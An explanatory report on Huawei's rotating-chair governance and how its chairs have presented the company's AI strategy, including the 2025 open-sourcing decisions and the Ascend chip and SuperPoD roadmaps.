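# Huawei's rotating chairs on AI: Eric Xu, Ken Hu, Meng Wanzhou, Guo Ping and David Wang

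## How Huawei's rotating chair works and who has held it

Huawei is a Chinese technology company based in Shenzhen. Ren Zhengfei founded it in 1987, and it became the world's largest supplier of telecommunications equipment. It has since added phones, cloud services and, from 2018, a family of AI chips named Ascend. Three deputy chairs of the board take turns leading the company for six months at a time, and they also present its AI plans in public. Five people have belonged to this group since the rotating chair took its present form in 2018: Eric Xu, Ken Hu, Guo Ping, Meng Wanzhou and David Wang. Xu's current turn runs from October 2026 to the end of March 2027.

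### From employee shareholders to the acting chair

Huawei has no outside investors. In its 2021 annual report, Huawei named two shareholders: a union that holds shares on behalf of staff, and Ren, who held about 0.84% of the capital. The union's scheme covered 131,507 current employees and retirees at the end of that year. Four steps link them to the person in charge.

1. Employees with voting shares elect a Representatives' Commission, with one vote per share. The Commission had 115 members in 2021, and they serve for five years.
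2. The Commission elects the 17 directors of the board, this time with one vote per person. The Shareholders' Meeting, which consists of the union and Ren, then votes them in.
3. The board elects deputy chairs and executive directors from its own ranks. Together they form its Executive Committee, which decides the issues that the full board delegates to it. The committee met 19 times in 2021, against 11 meetings of the full board.
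4. Three of the deputy chairs take six-month turns at leading both the board and the Executive Committee.

The board approves Huawei's strategic plan, its annual budget and the appointment of senior managers, so whoever leads it takes part in all of these decisions. If a director leaves, an alternate moves up in a preset order. In October 2026, DIGITIMES's *Huawei elevates consumer chief Gang He to board* (2026) reported that He Gang, who runs the consumer business, joined the board this way after Vincent Peng left the company.

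### Acting chair, rotating chairs, chairman and CEO

The acting chair is the rotating chair whose six-month turn it is, and the annual report calls that person the "foremost leader of the company" for those months. The other two keep the title of rotating chair while they wait, which often confuses outsiders. In December 2018, *Huawei's Rotating Chairman Finally Speaks Out* (Barrett, 2018) described a press meeting with Ken Hu, and a reader could easily have concluded that Hu was in charge, but the acting chair that month was Guo Ping. Huawei's English notices avoid this confusion with the clumsy title "Rotating and Acting Chair". Chinese does so more neatly with the word 当值 ("on duty"), as in *徐直军10月1日起当值华为轮值董事长* (2026), a report on Xu's latest turn in the business daily 每日经济新闻.

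Huawei also has a chairman who does not rotate, Liang Hua, who has held the post since March 2018. The acting chair leads the board's work, which the chairman would do at most companies.

Ren's role is the hardest to define. He has been CEO since 1988, and Huawei's *Corporate Governance* page lists him as an ordinary director, outside the Executive Committee. In *Huawei Switches to Rotating Chairman System With Ren Zhengfei Remaining CEO*, Li (2018) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that Ren has a veto on the board. Li did not explain what the veto covers or whether Ren had ever used it, and Huawei's governance page does not mention one. The claim therefore rests on a press report, but it is plausible because Ren is the founder and one of only two parties at the Shareholders' Meeting. Huawei is unlikely to present a major AI plan on stage against his wishes.

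### How the rotation grew

The idea goes back to 2004 and had a lot to do with Ren's reluctance to take a title. Guo Ping told Fortune magazine in an interview (Lev-Ram, 2013, *Huawei's Guo Ping on his company's unusual governance structure*) that the consulting firm Mercer helped Huawei set up an executive management team and proposed Ren as its chair. Ren refused and wanted the other members to take turns, so eight people did.

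The rotating CEOs came next. Guo dated the change to 2012, but in a later biography of Ken Hu, in Huawei's *Notice on Rotating Chairman Tenure* (2019), the company put the start of his time as rotating CEO at October 2011. Three deputy chairs now shared the job in six-month turns. By Guo's account, the one on duty answered for financial results and took the lead in a crisis. Some decisions he could take alone. Others needed a majority of the seven-person management team, or had to go to the board, which met every month. Ren attended those board meetings but was not one of the seven. (Guo credited the idea to an American management book, *Flight of the Buffalo*, and its image of migrating birds that take turns at the front of the V.)

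Ren gave his reasons in the 2011 annual report, quoted in InvestSMART's *A collective of Huawei emperors*. He wrote that telecoms companies that had once led the world had vanished, and he saw no guarantee that Huawei would survive. He argued that daily business overwhelms a single CEO, whereas a group has time to think about direction. He also worried about favouritism, because a new sole chief brings in his own people and the old ones leave, while under a rotation the former chief remains part of the leadership. He was unsure the system would work, writing that "Time will tell if the rotating CEO system is the right move or not". Profit had fallen 53% that year, to 1.85 billion US dollars, even though sales rose almost 12%, which may have made an experiment easier to justify.

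Outsiders questioned how much had changed. In a May Fortune article, Lev-Ram (2013) wrote that Ren was still in charge and that it was unclear how much power the acting CEOs had.

In March 2018 Huawei replaced its rotating CEO with a rotating chair. Guo, Xu and Hu continued to take turns under the new title, and Ren remained CEO. The change was smaller than the new title suggests, because under Huawei's *Notice on Rotating CEO Tenure* (2017), the last rotating CEO, Ken Hu, already chaired the Executive Committee and was responsible for operations and crises across the company. The new role added leadership of the full board. Huawei has published a principle of "collective leadership", under which the company's fate must not depend on any one person, but this doesn't explain the change because it fits the old system just as well. Li, in *Huawei makes first management shuffle in six years*,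 found analysts puzzled, including Bryan Ma of the research firm IDC, who could not see how the new arrangement would help. The same reshuffle made Meng Wanzhou, Ren's daughter, a fourth deputy chair, but she did not yet join the rotation.

### The people and their terms

Huawei's executives use English first names abroad and their Chinese names, family name first, at home. The details below come from the biographies in Huawei's 2021 annual report and from its current list of directors.

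| Name in English | Chinese name | Career |
|---|---|---|
| Eric Xu | Xu Zhijun (徐直军) | Born 1967, joined 1993. Ran wireless network products, then strategy and marketing, then all products. |
| Ken Hu | Hu Houkun (胡厚崑) | Born 1968, joined 1990. Ran sales in China, Latin America and then worldwide; now an ordinary director. |
| Sabrina Meng | Meng Wanzhou (孟晚舟) | Joined 1993. Built up the group's finance organisation and became chief financial officer. |
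| Guo Ping | Guo Ping (郭平) | Born 1966, joined 1988. Was chief legal officer and head of the device business; now chairs the Supervisory Board. |
| David Wang | Wang Tao (汪涛) | Born 1972, joined 1997. Ran the wireless and network product lines, then the whole infrastructure business. |
| Howard Liang | Liang Hua (梁华) | Born 1964, joined 1995. Was chief supply chain officer and chief financial officer; permanent chairman, outside the rotation. |

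The best single record of the turns is the schedule in Huawei's 2021 annual report, which runs from October 2018 to March 2023. Huawei also posts a notice at each handover. Seven of these, from the 2018 *Notice on Rotating Chairman Tenure* for Guo to the notice of the same title for Xu's turn in late 2022, match the schedule exactly.

| Term | Acting chair | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| April to September 2018 | Eric Xu (probably) | Order of rotation |
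| October 2018 to March 2019 | Guo Ping | Annual report and notice |
| April to September 2019 | Ken Hu | Annual report and notice |
| October 2019 to March 2020 | Eric Xu | Annual report and notice |
| April to September 2020 | Guo Ping | Annual report and notice |
| October 2020 to March 2021 | Ken Hu | Annual report and notice |
| April to September 2021 | Eric Xu | Annual report |
| October 2021 to March 2022 | Guo Ping | Annual report and notice |
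| April to September 2022 | Ken Hu | Annual report |
| October 2022 to March 2023 | Eric Xu | Annual report and notice |
| April to September 2023 | Meng Wanzhou | Notice |
| October 2023 to March 2024 | Ken Hu | Unofficial copy of notice |
| April to September 2024 | Eric Xu | Notice |
| October 2024 to March 2025 | Meng Wanzhou | Press report of Huawei's announcement |
| April to September 2025 | Eric Xu | Notice |
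| October 2025 to March 2026 | Meng Wanzhou | Press reports of notice |
| April to September 2026 | David Wang | Notice |
| October 2026 to March 2027 | Eric Xu | Press reports of notice |

The first row is an inference. The published schedule starts with Guo in October 2018, but the order was always Xu, Guo, Hu, and Hu had just finished the last turn as rotating CEO, so Xu probably came next.

Guo left the rotation in the spring of 2022. He was still a deputy chair on 28 March, and his turn ended on 31 March. CGTN (2022) reported on 2 April that he had moved to the head of the Supervisory Board, which oversees the directors on the shareholders' behalf. Pandaily's *Meng Wanzhou to Serve as Rotating Chairwoman of Huawei* reported that Meng took his place among the three. She was not yet running Huawei, though some headlines gave that impression. Hu and Xu had the next two turns, and SHINE's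 *Huawei CFO Meng Wanzhou named chairwoman in rotating role* noted that the company had given no starting date for hers. Meng, who had returned to China in 2021 after nearly three years of detention in Canada, first acted as chair from 1 April 2023, according to Huawei's *Notice on Rotating Chair Tenure* for that term.

Ken Hu's last turn ran from October 2023 to March 2024. The direct source, Huawei Update's *Huawei Rotating Chairman 2023*, is weak because the site is unofficial and repeats company news. But Hu was next in the order, and the dates fill the gap between Meng's turn and Xu's, which began in April 2024 according to Huawei's *Notice on Rotating Chairman Tenure*. Meng followed Xu that October, according to Reuters' *Huawei's Meng Wanzhou takes over as rotating chairperson*.

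Hu was then due to take the turn starting in April 2025, but Huawei gave it to Xu, only six months after his previous one. Huawei's notices usually cite only the rotation system, but its *Notice on Rotating Chair Tenure* for April 2025 also cites "business strategy arrangements", without saying what they were. So Hu had dropped out of the rotation a year before he lost the title that went with it. Meng held the next term, from October 2025 to March 2026, according to TMTPOST's *Meng Wanzhou Assumes Role as Rotating Chair of Huawei* (2025) and DIGITIMES's *Huawei announces Meng Wanzhou as rotating chair*, which both relied on Huawei's website.

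The formal change followed in the spring of 2026. Caixin's *Huawei Names Wang Tao Vice Chairman in Leadership Reshuffle* (2026) reported that David Wang had replaced Hu as deputy chair, that Hu stayed on as a director, and that the move was part of a gradual generational shift. The shift is indeed gradual, since Wang is four years younger than Hu, and Xu, who is older than both, kept his seat. Under Huawei's *Notice on Rotating Chair Tenure* for the new term, Wang was rotating chair from April to September 2026, which would have been Hu's turn. Xu took over on 1 October, as Telecompaper's *Xu appointed as Huawei's rotating chairman* also reported. By March 2027 he will have led the board for three of the last six terms, more than anyone else in a period when AI computing has become central to Huawei's plans.

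### Who gives the main speech, and for whom

These executives speak at two yearly events. The Huawei Analyst Summit is a spring meeting with industry analysts. According to Huawei, Xu spoke there in April 2018 and mentioned that he had also outlined the company's position on AI at the 2017 summit. Huawei Connect is a larger conference for customers, partners and developers, usually held in Shanghai in September. Forrester's *Key Takeaways From Huawei Connect 2018* put attendance that year at more than 25,000 visitors and 1,500 partners.

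The acting chair is likely, but not certain, to give the main speech at Huawei's conference. When the conference falls in September, near the end of an April-to-September term, the acting chair has already led the board for five months. Ken Hu was acting chair when he gave the 2019 keynote, which Huawei (2019) published on 18 September. David Wang was acting chair when he gave the latest one on 17 September 2026, according to 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026). The exception is 2018, when the conference opened on 10 October. Guo Ping had been acting chair for ten days, but Xu announced the company's AI strategy, according to Huawei (2018). Huawei may have planned the speech during Xu's turn as acting chair, or may have chosen him because he had presented AI to the analysts two years running.

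Xu presented the 2018 AI plan as Huawei's strategy while somebody else held the chair, so its authority cannot have come from his being on duty. The board approves the strategic plan, and the rotating chairs sit on the board whether or not it is their turn. A strategy or product date in a main Huawei Connect speech is therefore best read as company policy rather than personal opinion, and a handover in October is no reason to expect the policy to change. However, the speaker is addressing customers and has every reason to make the policy sound good. Interviews deserve more caution, because a chair answering a reporter's question may well go beyond anything the board has approved, especially when making predictions.

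Executives who are not rotating chairs also give keynotes. David Wang gave one in 2023, when Huawei (2023) still listed him as an executive director, and Zhang Ping'an, the head of Huawei's cloud business, gave the second day's keynote in 2025 (Huawei, 2025). Those speeches represent the plans of a business unit.

### The computing terms in the speeches

The chairs mostly promise computing power, which they describe in a few technical terms. Training produces an AI model through a long calculation that adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model's outputs improve. Inference is the use of the finished model, such as to answer a question. Both need chips that do huge amounts of simple arithmetic in parallel. Nvidia, the American market leader, sells GPUs for this, and Huawei calls its equivalent chips NPUs, or neural processing units. A chip's performance depends partly on its process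 node, the generation of manufacturing behind it, because newer nodes fit more transistors, and more efficient ones, into the same area. It also depends on memory, because a fast processor sits idle if data arrives too slowly. Makers therefore package high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips, right beside the processor. Speed is measured in FLOPS, or arithmetic operations per second. A PFLOPS is 10^15 of them, an EFLOPS 10^18 and a ZFLOPS 10^21. These figures mean little without the number format. FP8 stores each number in 8 bits and FP4 in 4, and a chip can usually do more operations per second on shorter numbers, though less precisely. Comparing an FP4 figure for one chip with an FP8 figure for another therefore makes the first look better than it is.

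## What the chairs say AI is for and how Huawei will earn from it

The chairs' view of what AI is for has hardly changed since 2018. They describe it as a technology that every industry can use and that needs enormous computing power, which Huawei would like to supply. Their plan for making money from it has changed more. Eric Xu began by offering something at every layer, from the chip to the finished application. By 2025 he was promising that Huawei would make its money from hardware and give most of the software away.

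### Xu's strategy of 2018

In October 2018 Xu presented AI at Huawei Connect as a new general-purpose technology, the economists' name for an invention, like electricity, that spreads through the whole economy. The label suits a supplier, because a company that sells the equipment does not have to guess which industry will find the best use for it. As Huawei summarised the speech, the strategy had five parts:

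1. Research into machine learning that needs less data, computing and energy, that customers can trust, and that runs with less human work.
2. A "full-stack, all-scenario" range of AI products.
3. An open ecosystem, meaning joint work with universities, industries and partners, and the training of AI specialists.
4. AI features in the products Huawei already sold.
5. AI in Huawei's own routine work, to raise efficiency and quality.

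The second part was the new business. By "full stack" Xu meant four layers of technology, each resting on the one below. From the bottom up, they were:

- Chips: the Ascend series, which share one architecture from data centres down to small devices.
- Chip enablement: CANN, a library of operators (the basic calculations that make up a model, such as multiplying two tables of numbers) and a toolkit for writing more of them.
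- A framework: MindSpore, in which developers train a model and then run it.
- Application enablement: ModelArts, an online service for the whole process of building a model, together with programming interfaces and ready-made solutions.

"All scenarios" meant the places where AI runs: public and private clouds, industrial devices, phones, and "edge" computers close to the source of the data. The chips shared an architecture, so Huawei expected developers to be able to move an application easily between these places. Customers could rent all this through Huawei's cloud or buy it as accelerator cards and servers.

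Xu was fairly sober about the technology. According to The Nation's *Huawei unveils all-stack AI strategy, releases chips* (2018), he complained that AI projects took too much manual labour, especially in labelling data, and that data scientists were scarce. He wanted automated tools that would make AI an ordinary skill for application developers. He also warned against using AI on problems it could not solve, and said "finding the right problem is more important than devising a novel solution".

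### Hu, Guo and Meng: from computing to All Intelligence

Ken Hu made the business case a year later. In a 2019 speech extracted in TelecomLead's *Huawei* (2019), he called the statistical methods behind AI a form of brute force. To teach an algorithm to recognize a cat, developers feed it millions of images and let it work out the pattern, which takes a lot of computing power. Huawei estimated at the time that AI would make up more than 80% of the world's computing within five years, and Hu valued the future computing market at over two trillion US dollars. He also had to persuade people who thought of Huawei as a network company. Sixth Tone (2019) quoted him as saying that an intelligent world needs both connections and computing.

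Hu ruled out selling Huawei's processors directly. Customers would get them through cloud services, and partners would get them as components to build into their own products. Huawei would also put another 1.5 billion dollars into its developer programme over five years, aiming to support five million developers. The plan was already based on the reasoning behind the 2025 decisions, that Huawei spends money on developers and earns it back on systems that contain its chips.

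Guo Ping said less about AI itself. According to Huawei (2020), he said in his 2020 speech that AI was one of five fields that would create value together, alongside connectivity, computing, cloud services and industry applications. He wanted governments and companies to build AI into their main business systems. He compared the first four fields to electricity a century ago, and industry applications to the appliances that run on it. He said, "Huawei will generate the power, and our partners can harness it."

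Meng Wanzhou announced Huawei's All Intelligence strategy on 20 September 2023, and Huawei (2023) named her as the speaker in its release. Ken Hu sometimes gets the credit, perhaps because he took over as acting chair eleven days later. TechNode's *Meng Wanzhou unveils Huawei's all intelligence strategy for the next decade* (2023) placed it in a series of once-a-decade strategies, after "All IP" in 2003 and "All Cloud" in 2013.

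Meng said Huawei aimed to connect all things, model all applications and compute all decisions (KrASIA, *Huawei announces all intelligence strategy to promote deep AI integration across industries*, 2023). These aims are too broad to test, but her commitment to supply computing was firmer. She called computing power the core driving force of AI and promised a solid computing base for China and a second choice for the rest of the world (Ma, *Huawei embraces all-intelligence strategy*, 2023). She did not discuss specific products (South China Morning Post, *Huawei heir-apparent Meng Wanzhou sets AI as the Chinese giant’s business focus*).

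Meng took the same position when Huawei published its 2025 results, promising to "keep cultivating the developer ecosystem", according to Converge Digest's *Huawei sees AI-led growth in 2025 amid carrier spending slowdown*. The company reported revenue of 880.9 billion yuan and attributed growth in its computing business to demand for AI infrastructure.

At the Huawei Analyst Summit in April 2024, Xu said the company would advance AI and its ecosystem, use AI to make its own products more competitive, bring it into internal management, and fund basic research (Huawei, 2024). The products included telecom networks that largely run themselves, driving systems for cars, and the phone assistant Celia. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to revolutionize network operations and maintenance* (2024) found that the strategy was broad but lacked specifics and targets, and that there was no progress report on the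 self-running networks.

### Which companies need their own data centre or model

Xu gave his most useful speech for customers in September 2024. He opened with a vision of the future company, which Huawei's *Paving the Way for All Intelligence, and Amplifying Industrial Digitalization and Intelligence* (2024) summed up as "six A's". Such a company would have services that adapt to each user, products that improve themselves, operations that run on their own and an AI assistant for every employee. All four would depend on digital records of everything the company does and on computing infrastructure built for AI.

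Xu then told his audience what they could do without. Energy Monitor published the speech in full, and it contains three arguments.

He argued first that most companies do not need a large AI data centre of their own. AI servers need stronger power supplies and cooling than ordinary ones, and a new generation arrives every one to two years. An owner therefore ends up with too much capacity or too little. If the owner trains a model on both old and new machines, the old ones slow down the new ones. A normal IT department also lacks the expertise to maintain such a system.

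Not every company needs to train its own foundation model, a large general model that others can adapt to particular tasks, either. Xu said that training one requires roughly 10 trillion tokens, the word fragments a language model processes. Good data on that scale is expensive and hard to find. Training takes months or even years, which delays any benefit to the business, and few people have done it before.

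Finally, he said that many applications work well with a small model. He based this on Huawei's experience with Pangu, its family of AI models, which it had introduced to industry customers in 2021. A model's size is its number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

| Parameters | Uses that Xu considered suitable |
|---|---|
| About 1 billion | Rain forecasts, drug molecule optimisation and other scientific predictions; phones and PCs |
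| Over 10 billion | Work in one domain, such as coding, answering questions from a knowledge base, or assisting bank staff |
| About 100 billion | Complex language tasks, or tasks that combine text with images and other media |

These are orders of magnitude rather than exact thresholds. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Rotating Chairman Xu Zhijun* (2024) translates them from the Chinese as "billions", "tens of billions" and "hundreds of billions".

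Xu admitted that the rush to build was good for a seller of computing equipment, but did not think it would last. His advice still clearly served Huawei's interests, because the alternative he recommended was Huawei Cloud. Customers could rent Ascend chips there and use Pangu or other companies' models, and Huawei would defend them in court against claims that the output infringed intellectual property. His arguments about cost and expertise are sound regardless, and have become stronger as models have grown. The size guide, however, is out of date. David Wang's figures from September 2026, in 财经网, show phone models rising from 3 billion parameters in 2024 to 30 billion, and the largest models heading for 10 trillion.

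### Artificial general intelligence and risk

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Xu's clearest statement on it is a brief response to the worry that more efficient training might reduce demand for chips. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that anyone could download, and its training methods used far less computing power than people had thought necessary. Xu (2025), in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, acknowledged the savings but said that AGI and physical AI, which controls machines such as robots and vehicles, "will still need a massive amount of computing power". He concluded that computing power would remain the key to AI, especially in China.

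Xu did not say when he expected AGI, how he defined it or how much computing it would take, so the claim is closer to a sales argument than a forecast. He had better evidence in the same speech. After R1 came out, Huawei Cloud worked around the clock to keep up with DeepSeek's users, and Huawei's engineers spent the months to the end of April improving how its chips ran such models. Cheaper training had led to more use, which also takes computing power. Wang made a similar case in 2026, putting China's daily use at about 500 trillion tokens and expecting it to reach the order of 10^18 by 2030, some 2,000 times as much. This is a supplier's projection of its own market, but the growth it predicts fits what happened after R1.

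A longer set of remarks on AGI at the 2024 Analyst Summit came from Zhou Hong, the head of Huawei's research institute, not from Xu. The other leaders have been vaguer. Wang and Guo both said in September 2026 that AI may be humanity's last technological revolution, a phrase Ren Zhengfei had used in June 2025. Ren added that AI would take decades or centuries to develop, so he probably did not mean that AGI was near.

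The chairs have said little about the dangers of AI beyond Xu's promises in 2024 that Huawei would take part in global AI governance, review its products before launch, consider AI's long-term effects on society and act to prevent harmful uses.

### The four decisions of August 2025

DeepSeek's success also brought Huawei complaints. Many more customers were trying to run a demanding model on Ascend chips, and they told the company what was wrong with them. Xu gave Huawei's response on 5 August 2025 at an industry meeting in Beijing, and repeated it at Huawei Connect that September:

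| Decision | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Earn money from AI mainly through hardware | None |
| Open CANN, in the version for the Ascend 910B and 910C | 31 December 2025 |
| Make the Mind series of application kits and development tools fully open source | 31 December 2025 |
| Make the openPangu foundation models fully open source | None |

Xu said Huawei would open only the interfaces to CANN's compiler, which translates a program into instructions for the chip, and to its virtual instruction set. Outside developers can connect their own tools to these parts, but Xu did not promise them the code. The rest of CANN would become open source, and later versions would follow as new chips came out. Xinhua's *Huawei open-sources chip software ecosystem* (2025) reported a full open-source release, which is broader than what Xu described.

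A company that gives away its software can still sell more chips, because the software is part of what makes a chip useful. A company that trains its models on Nvidia's chips has code that relies on CUDA, Nvidia's closed software layer, and engineers who are used to it. To move to Ascend, it has to adapt and test that code. When an operator runs slowly or fails, it has to wait for Huawei to fix it unless the code is open, in which case its own engineers can find the fault, write a better operator and share it with other customers. Huawei gives up little revenue by opening the code, because people who run models with CANN need Ascend chips. In *Huawei Open-Sources CANN Toolkit for Ascend AI GPUs* (2025), TrendForce also expected the move to make the chips easier to use and to speed up outside development.

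The plan may still fail. CRN Asia's *Huawei's open-source gambit* described Huawei's openness as a bet that a growing ecosystem will compensate for weaker hardware. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* (2025) pointed out that AMD and Intel have both struggled to build a community that could rival CUDA's. Guo was more hopeful in 2026. Citing DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, he suggested that faster technological change in the AI era could weaken the protection that CUDA gives Nvidia. If he is right, customers will also find it easier to leave Ascend.

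Huawei seems to have kept most of its promises on software, though the exact dates are less certain. In Huawei's *Ascend* (2025), Zhang Dixuan, who runs the Ascend business, said the company would open-source all of CANN's operators by late September 2025 and the core components in December. He also offered outside developers 1,500 PFLOPS of computing power and 30,000 development boards a year. Huawei (2025) announced in September that the Mind series components were "now fully open-source". That was probably premature, because Zhang's list for December included MindIE, the series' software for running trained models.

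By September 2026 CANN was operating as a regular open-source community. Wang reported that 61% of its developers now came from outside Huawei and that more than 5,200 developers were active each month. Most of the code therefore probably came out roughly on time, but this does not prove that Huawei had released everything by 31 December. Wang also counted more than 40 models that developers had trained on Ascend from the start. This figure is more impressive because training a model demands much more of the software than running a finished one, although 财经网 did not name the models or give their sizes.

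Huawei has meanwhile become less dependent on MindSpore, its own framework. Developers can now install support for Ascend chips from the website of PyTorch, a widely used open-source alternative, so they can try the chips without first learning a new framework.

### Wang and Guo in September 2026

Wang confirmed the whole approach on 17 September 2026. In the seven points listed in 凤凰网's *华为轮值董事长汪涛：公司AI战略核心是算力，坚持硬件变现* (2026), computing power is the core of the AI strategy and Huawei will keep earning from hardware. Huawei will build SuperPoDs and clusters, keep its software open, and let customers install the computing on their own premises or rent it. It will also put AI into devices and cars, and build networks that carry computing power to users. Wang called this "silicon-based black soil", meaning fertile ground in which other companies grow their models.

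The new element was a smaller role for Pangu. In April 2024 Xu had still presented it as a set of models for industry-specific problems. Wang said Pangu would now focus on making Huawei's own products more intelligent, according to the Shanghai Securities News (上海证券报) report *核心是算力！华为轮值董事长谈AI战略* (2026). For everyone else, Huawei would support the leading models from other developers. This makes commercial sense under the hardware rule, since a model company is more likely to buy chips from a supplier that isn't competing for its customers.

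Two days earlier Huawei had published a talk by Guo to new employees on its staff forum. Guo heads the Supervisory Board and was not setting policy, but he explained the reasoning more frankly than the chairs do on stage. He said that Huawei's goal in computing and communications technology is to become Nvidia, and that its strength in this business is helping customers build excellent models and making sure any model in the world runs well on its systems. Yicai Global's *Huawei Sees AI as Major Growth Opportunity, Supervisory Board Chief Says* (2026) reports his view that China trails the United States in computing power, roughly equals it in talent, and has an advantage in applying data and finding industrial uses.

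Guo wanted Huawei to copy Nvidia in only some of its businesses. According to the fullest account, 上海证券报's *华为高层内部万字长文* (2026), he said phones and driving systems should ideally have their own models, because most open models come only with their weights, the finished parameters, and are hard to train further. He said Huawei Cloud must also have its own competitive models, or it will lose business as cloud services and AI merge. Wang's plan for Pangu fits Guo's position only if Wang counts cloud services among Huawei's own products. If he does, Huawei will keep competing with some of the model developers it hopes to supply.

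Guo also conceded that Huawei did not dominate the field despite its early start on large models. 张 (2026) also reported this in *近万字座谈纪要，华为监事会主席郭平谈大模型、半导体等业务布局*. Guo told the new employees not to be discouraged, because other big technology companies had also spent heavily without much success, while Anthropic, DeepSeek and the Chinese start-up Moonshot made the breakthroughs.

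## The Ascend chips and SuperPoDs: what was promised and what has arrived

Huawei's individual chips are well behind Nvidia's, so it tries to compensate by linking very large numbers of them into one machine. The chips in the plan Xu presented in September 2025 have arrived on time or are running early, but the machines have been much smaller than he described.

### The first chips and the 910C

Xu announced the first two Ascend chips at Huawei Connect in 2018. The Ascend 310 was a small chip for edge computers. The Ascend 910, which went on the market in 2019, was for data centres. According to the semiconductor analysts TechInsights, it had 32 cores, each of which could do 4,096 multiply-adds per clock cycle, at a billion cycles a second. Counting each multiply-add as two operations, that makes about 0.26 PFLOPS at FP16, meaning on 16-bit numbers. The chip had 32 GB of HBM, which it could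 read at 1.2 terabytes per second (TB/s).

By 2025 Huawei's main AI chip was the 910C, which combines two dies (pieces of silicon) in one package. Tom's Hardware puts it at 0.8 PFLOPS in FP16, with 128 GB of memory and 3.2 TB/s of bandwidth. Its rated speed is about 80% of that of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. Its actual speed may be lower. xpu.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910* cites since-deleted reports from DeepSeek that put it at 60% of the H100's.

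In March 2025 Huawei launched the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, which links up to 384 of these chips and reaches 300 PFLOPS. The chip analysts at SemiAnalysis calculated that this was almost double the computing power of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a cabinet of 72 GPUs, because Huawei used five times as many chips, each a third as fast as one of Nvidia's.

### The roadmap of September 2025

Xu promised a new generation every year, each with twice the computing power of the last. The table gives the plan as Xu presented it, with the 950PR's memory figures taken from TrendForce.

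| Chip | Planned date | FP8 speed | FP4 speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Q1 2026 | 1 PFLOPS | 2 PFLOPS | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | Q4 2026 | 1 PFLOPS | 2 PFLOPS | 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
| Ascend 960 | Q4 2027 | 2 PFLOPS | 4 PFLOPS | Twice the 950's | Twice the 950's |
| Ascend 970 | Q4 2028 | 4 PFLOPS | 8 PFLOPS | Not settled | At least 1.5 times the 960's |

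The 950PR and 950DT use the same die with different memory because the two stages of inference have different needs. In the prefill stage, the model reads all the tokens in the prompt together. The chip can fetch a set of parameters from memory once and apply it to thousands of tokens, so arithmetic speed is the limit. In the decode stage, the model writes its answer one token at a time. For every new token, the chip has to fetch the parameters again, along with the stored results for the conversation so far. It does little arithmetic on each byte, so memory bandwidth is the limit. Dividing each chip's FP8 speed by its memory bandwidth gives the number of operations it must do on every byte it fetches to stay busy: 625 for the 950PR and 250 for the 950DT. Huawei therefore sells the 950PR for prefill and recommendation systems, and the 950DT for decode and training.

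The split also saves scarce HBM. Huawei calls the 950PR's memory a low-cost HBM of its own design, but the research group Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones, which would leave the real HBM for the 950DT.

The 950 is rated at 1 PFLOPS in FP8, and the 910C, which has no native support for FP8, at 0.8 PFLOPS in FP16. The 950's higher figure comes entirely from the lower precision. An H100 does about 1 PFLOPS in FP16 and 2 in FP8, so by Epoch AI's method a 910C is worth about 0.8 of an H100 and a 950 only about 0.5. On 16-bit work the 950 is probably slower than the 910C. Huawei shrank each of the chip's two dies from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, which Epoch AI attributes to the need to produce more of them without defects.

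Lower precision still helps customers whose models tolerate it, because an 8-bit number takes half the space of a 16-bit one and half the time to move. But by Xu's own figures for whole machines, the gain per chip is small. He said the Atlas 950 SuperPoD would train models 17 times as fast as the Atlas 900 A3. It would have 21 times as many chips, so each would do about 80% as much training work as a 910C, though some of the loss may come from coordinating so many. For inference he gave a factor of 26.5, or about 1.24 per chip, and that relied on FP4. Zhou Yuefeng, who now runs Huawei Cloud, put the gain in inference efficiency at 20% or more in 华尔街见闻's *华为周跃峰：昇腾950智算集群将于9月30日启用*.

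The 950DT competes best on memory bandwidth. It has half the bandwidth of Nvidia's B300 but less than a sixth of the B300's FP4 speed. Epoch AI assumes it also costs about half as much, which would give customers about the same bandwidth per dollar.

However, buyers do not always get the specifications in the roadmap. The Atlas 350, an accelerator card with a 950PR chip, reaches 1.56 PFLOPS in FP4, with 112 GB of memory and 1.4 TB/s of bandwidth, according to Tom's Hardware. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, explain that only a fraction of the dies and memory stacks meet the target specification. Huawei sorts both into grades and pairs weaker memory with weaker processors.

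### How a SuperPoD works

The largest AI models do not fit on one chip, so developers divide them among many chips, which must constantly exchange results. In an ordinary cluster, eight chips share a server with fast links between them. Data sent to a chip in another server travels over a slower network, and the chips often sit idle until it arrives. Wang said in 财经网 that communication takes up more than 40% of training time in a cluster of 100,000 chips built this way.

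A SuperPoD extends the fast links across many cabinets. All its memory shares one set of addresses, so a chip can read and write memory in another cabinet directly, much as it uses its own.

The cables are the hard part. Copper carries a lot of data, but Xu said it can link two cabinets at most. Optical cable reaches much further but was not reliable enough for a machine with thousands of links. Existing technology also offered a fifth of the bandwidth Huawei needed between cabinets, and its delay of about 3 microseconds was 24% too long.

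Huawei's solution combines redesigned optical parts with UnifiedBus, a protocol it began researching in 2019. UnifiedBus handles faults at every layer, and can detect a broken optical path and switch to another in roughly 100 nanoseconds, without disrupting the application. Huawei states a range of over 200 metres and a latency of 2.1 microseconds. *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (陶, 2026) gives a round trip of 3 microseconds for a machine on display in July 2026. The two figures may be consistent, because Xu did not say whether the 2.1 microseconds covered one direction or both. The Atlas 900 A3 already used the first version of the protocol. Xu published the specifications of the second version so that other companies could build compatible parts.

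The idea that thousands of chips "work as one computer" is only partly true. In the 384-chip SuperPoD, any chip can send data to any other at full speed. According to Epoch AI, Huawei cannot maintain this with 8,192 chips, so it arranges them in levels: 64 chips in a cabinet, 16 cabinets in a group of 1,024, and eight groups in the full machine. Data for a distant chip passes through shared links, which may be congested. The 16 petabytes per second that Xu quoted for the Atlas 950 is each chip's 2 TB/s multiplied by 8,192. It doesn't measure how much data can cross from one end of the machine to the other, which Huawei has not published.

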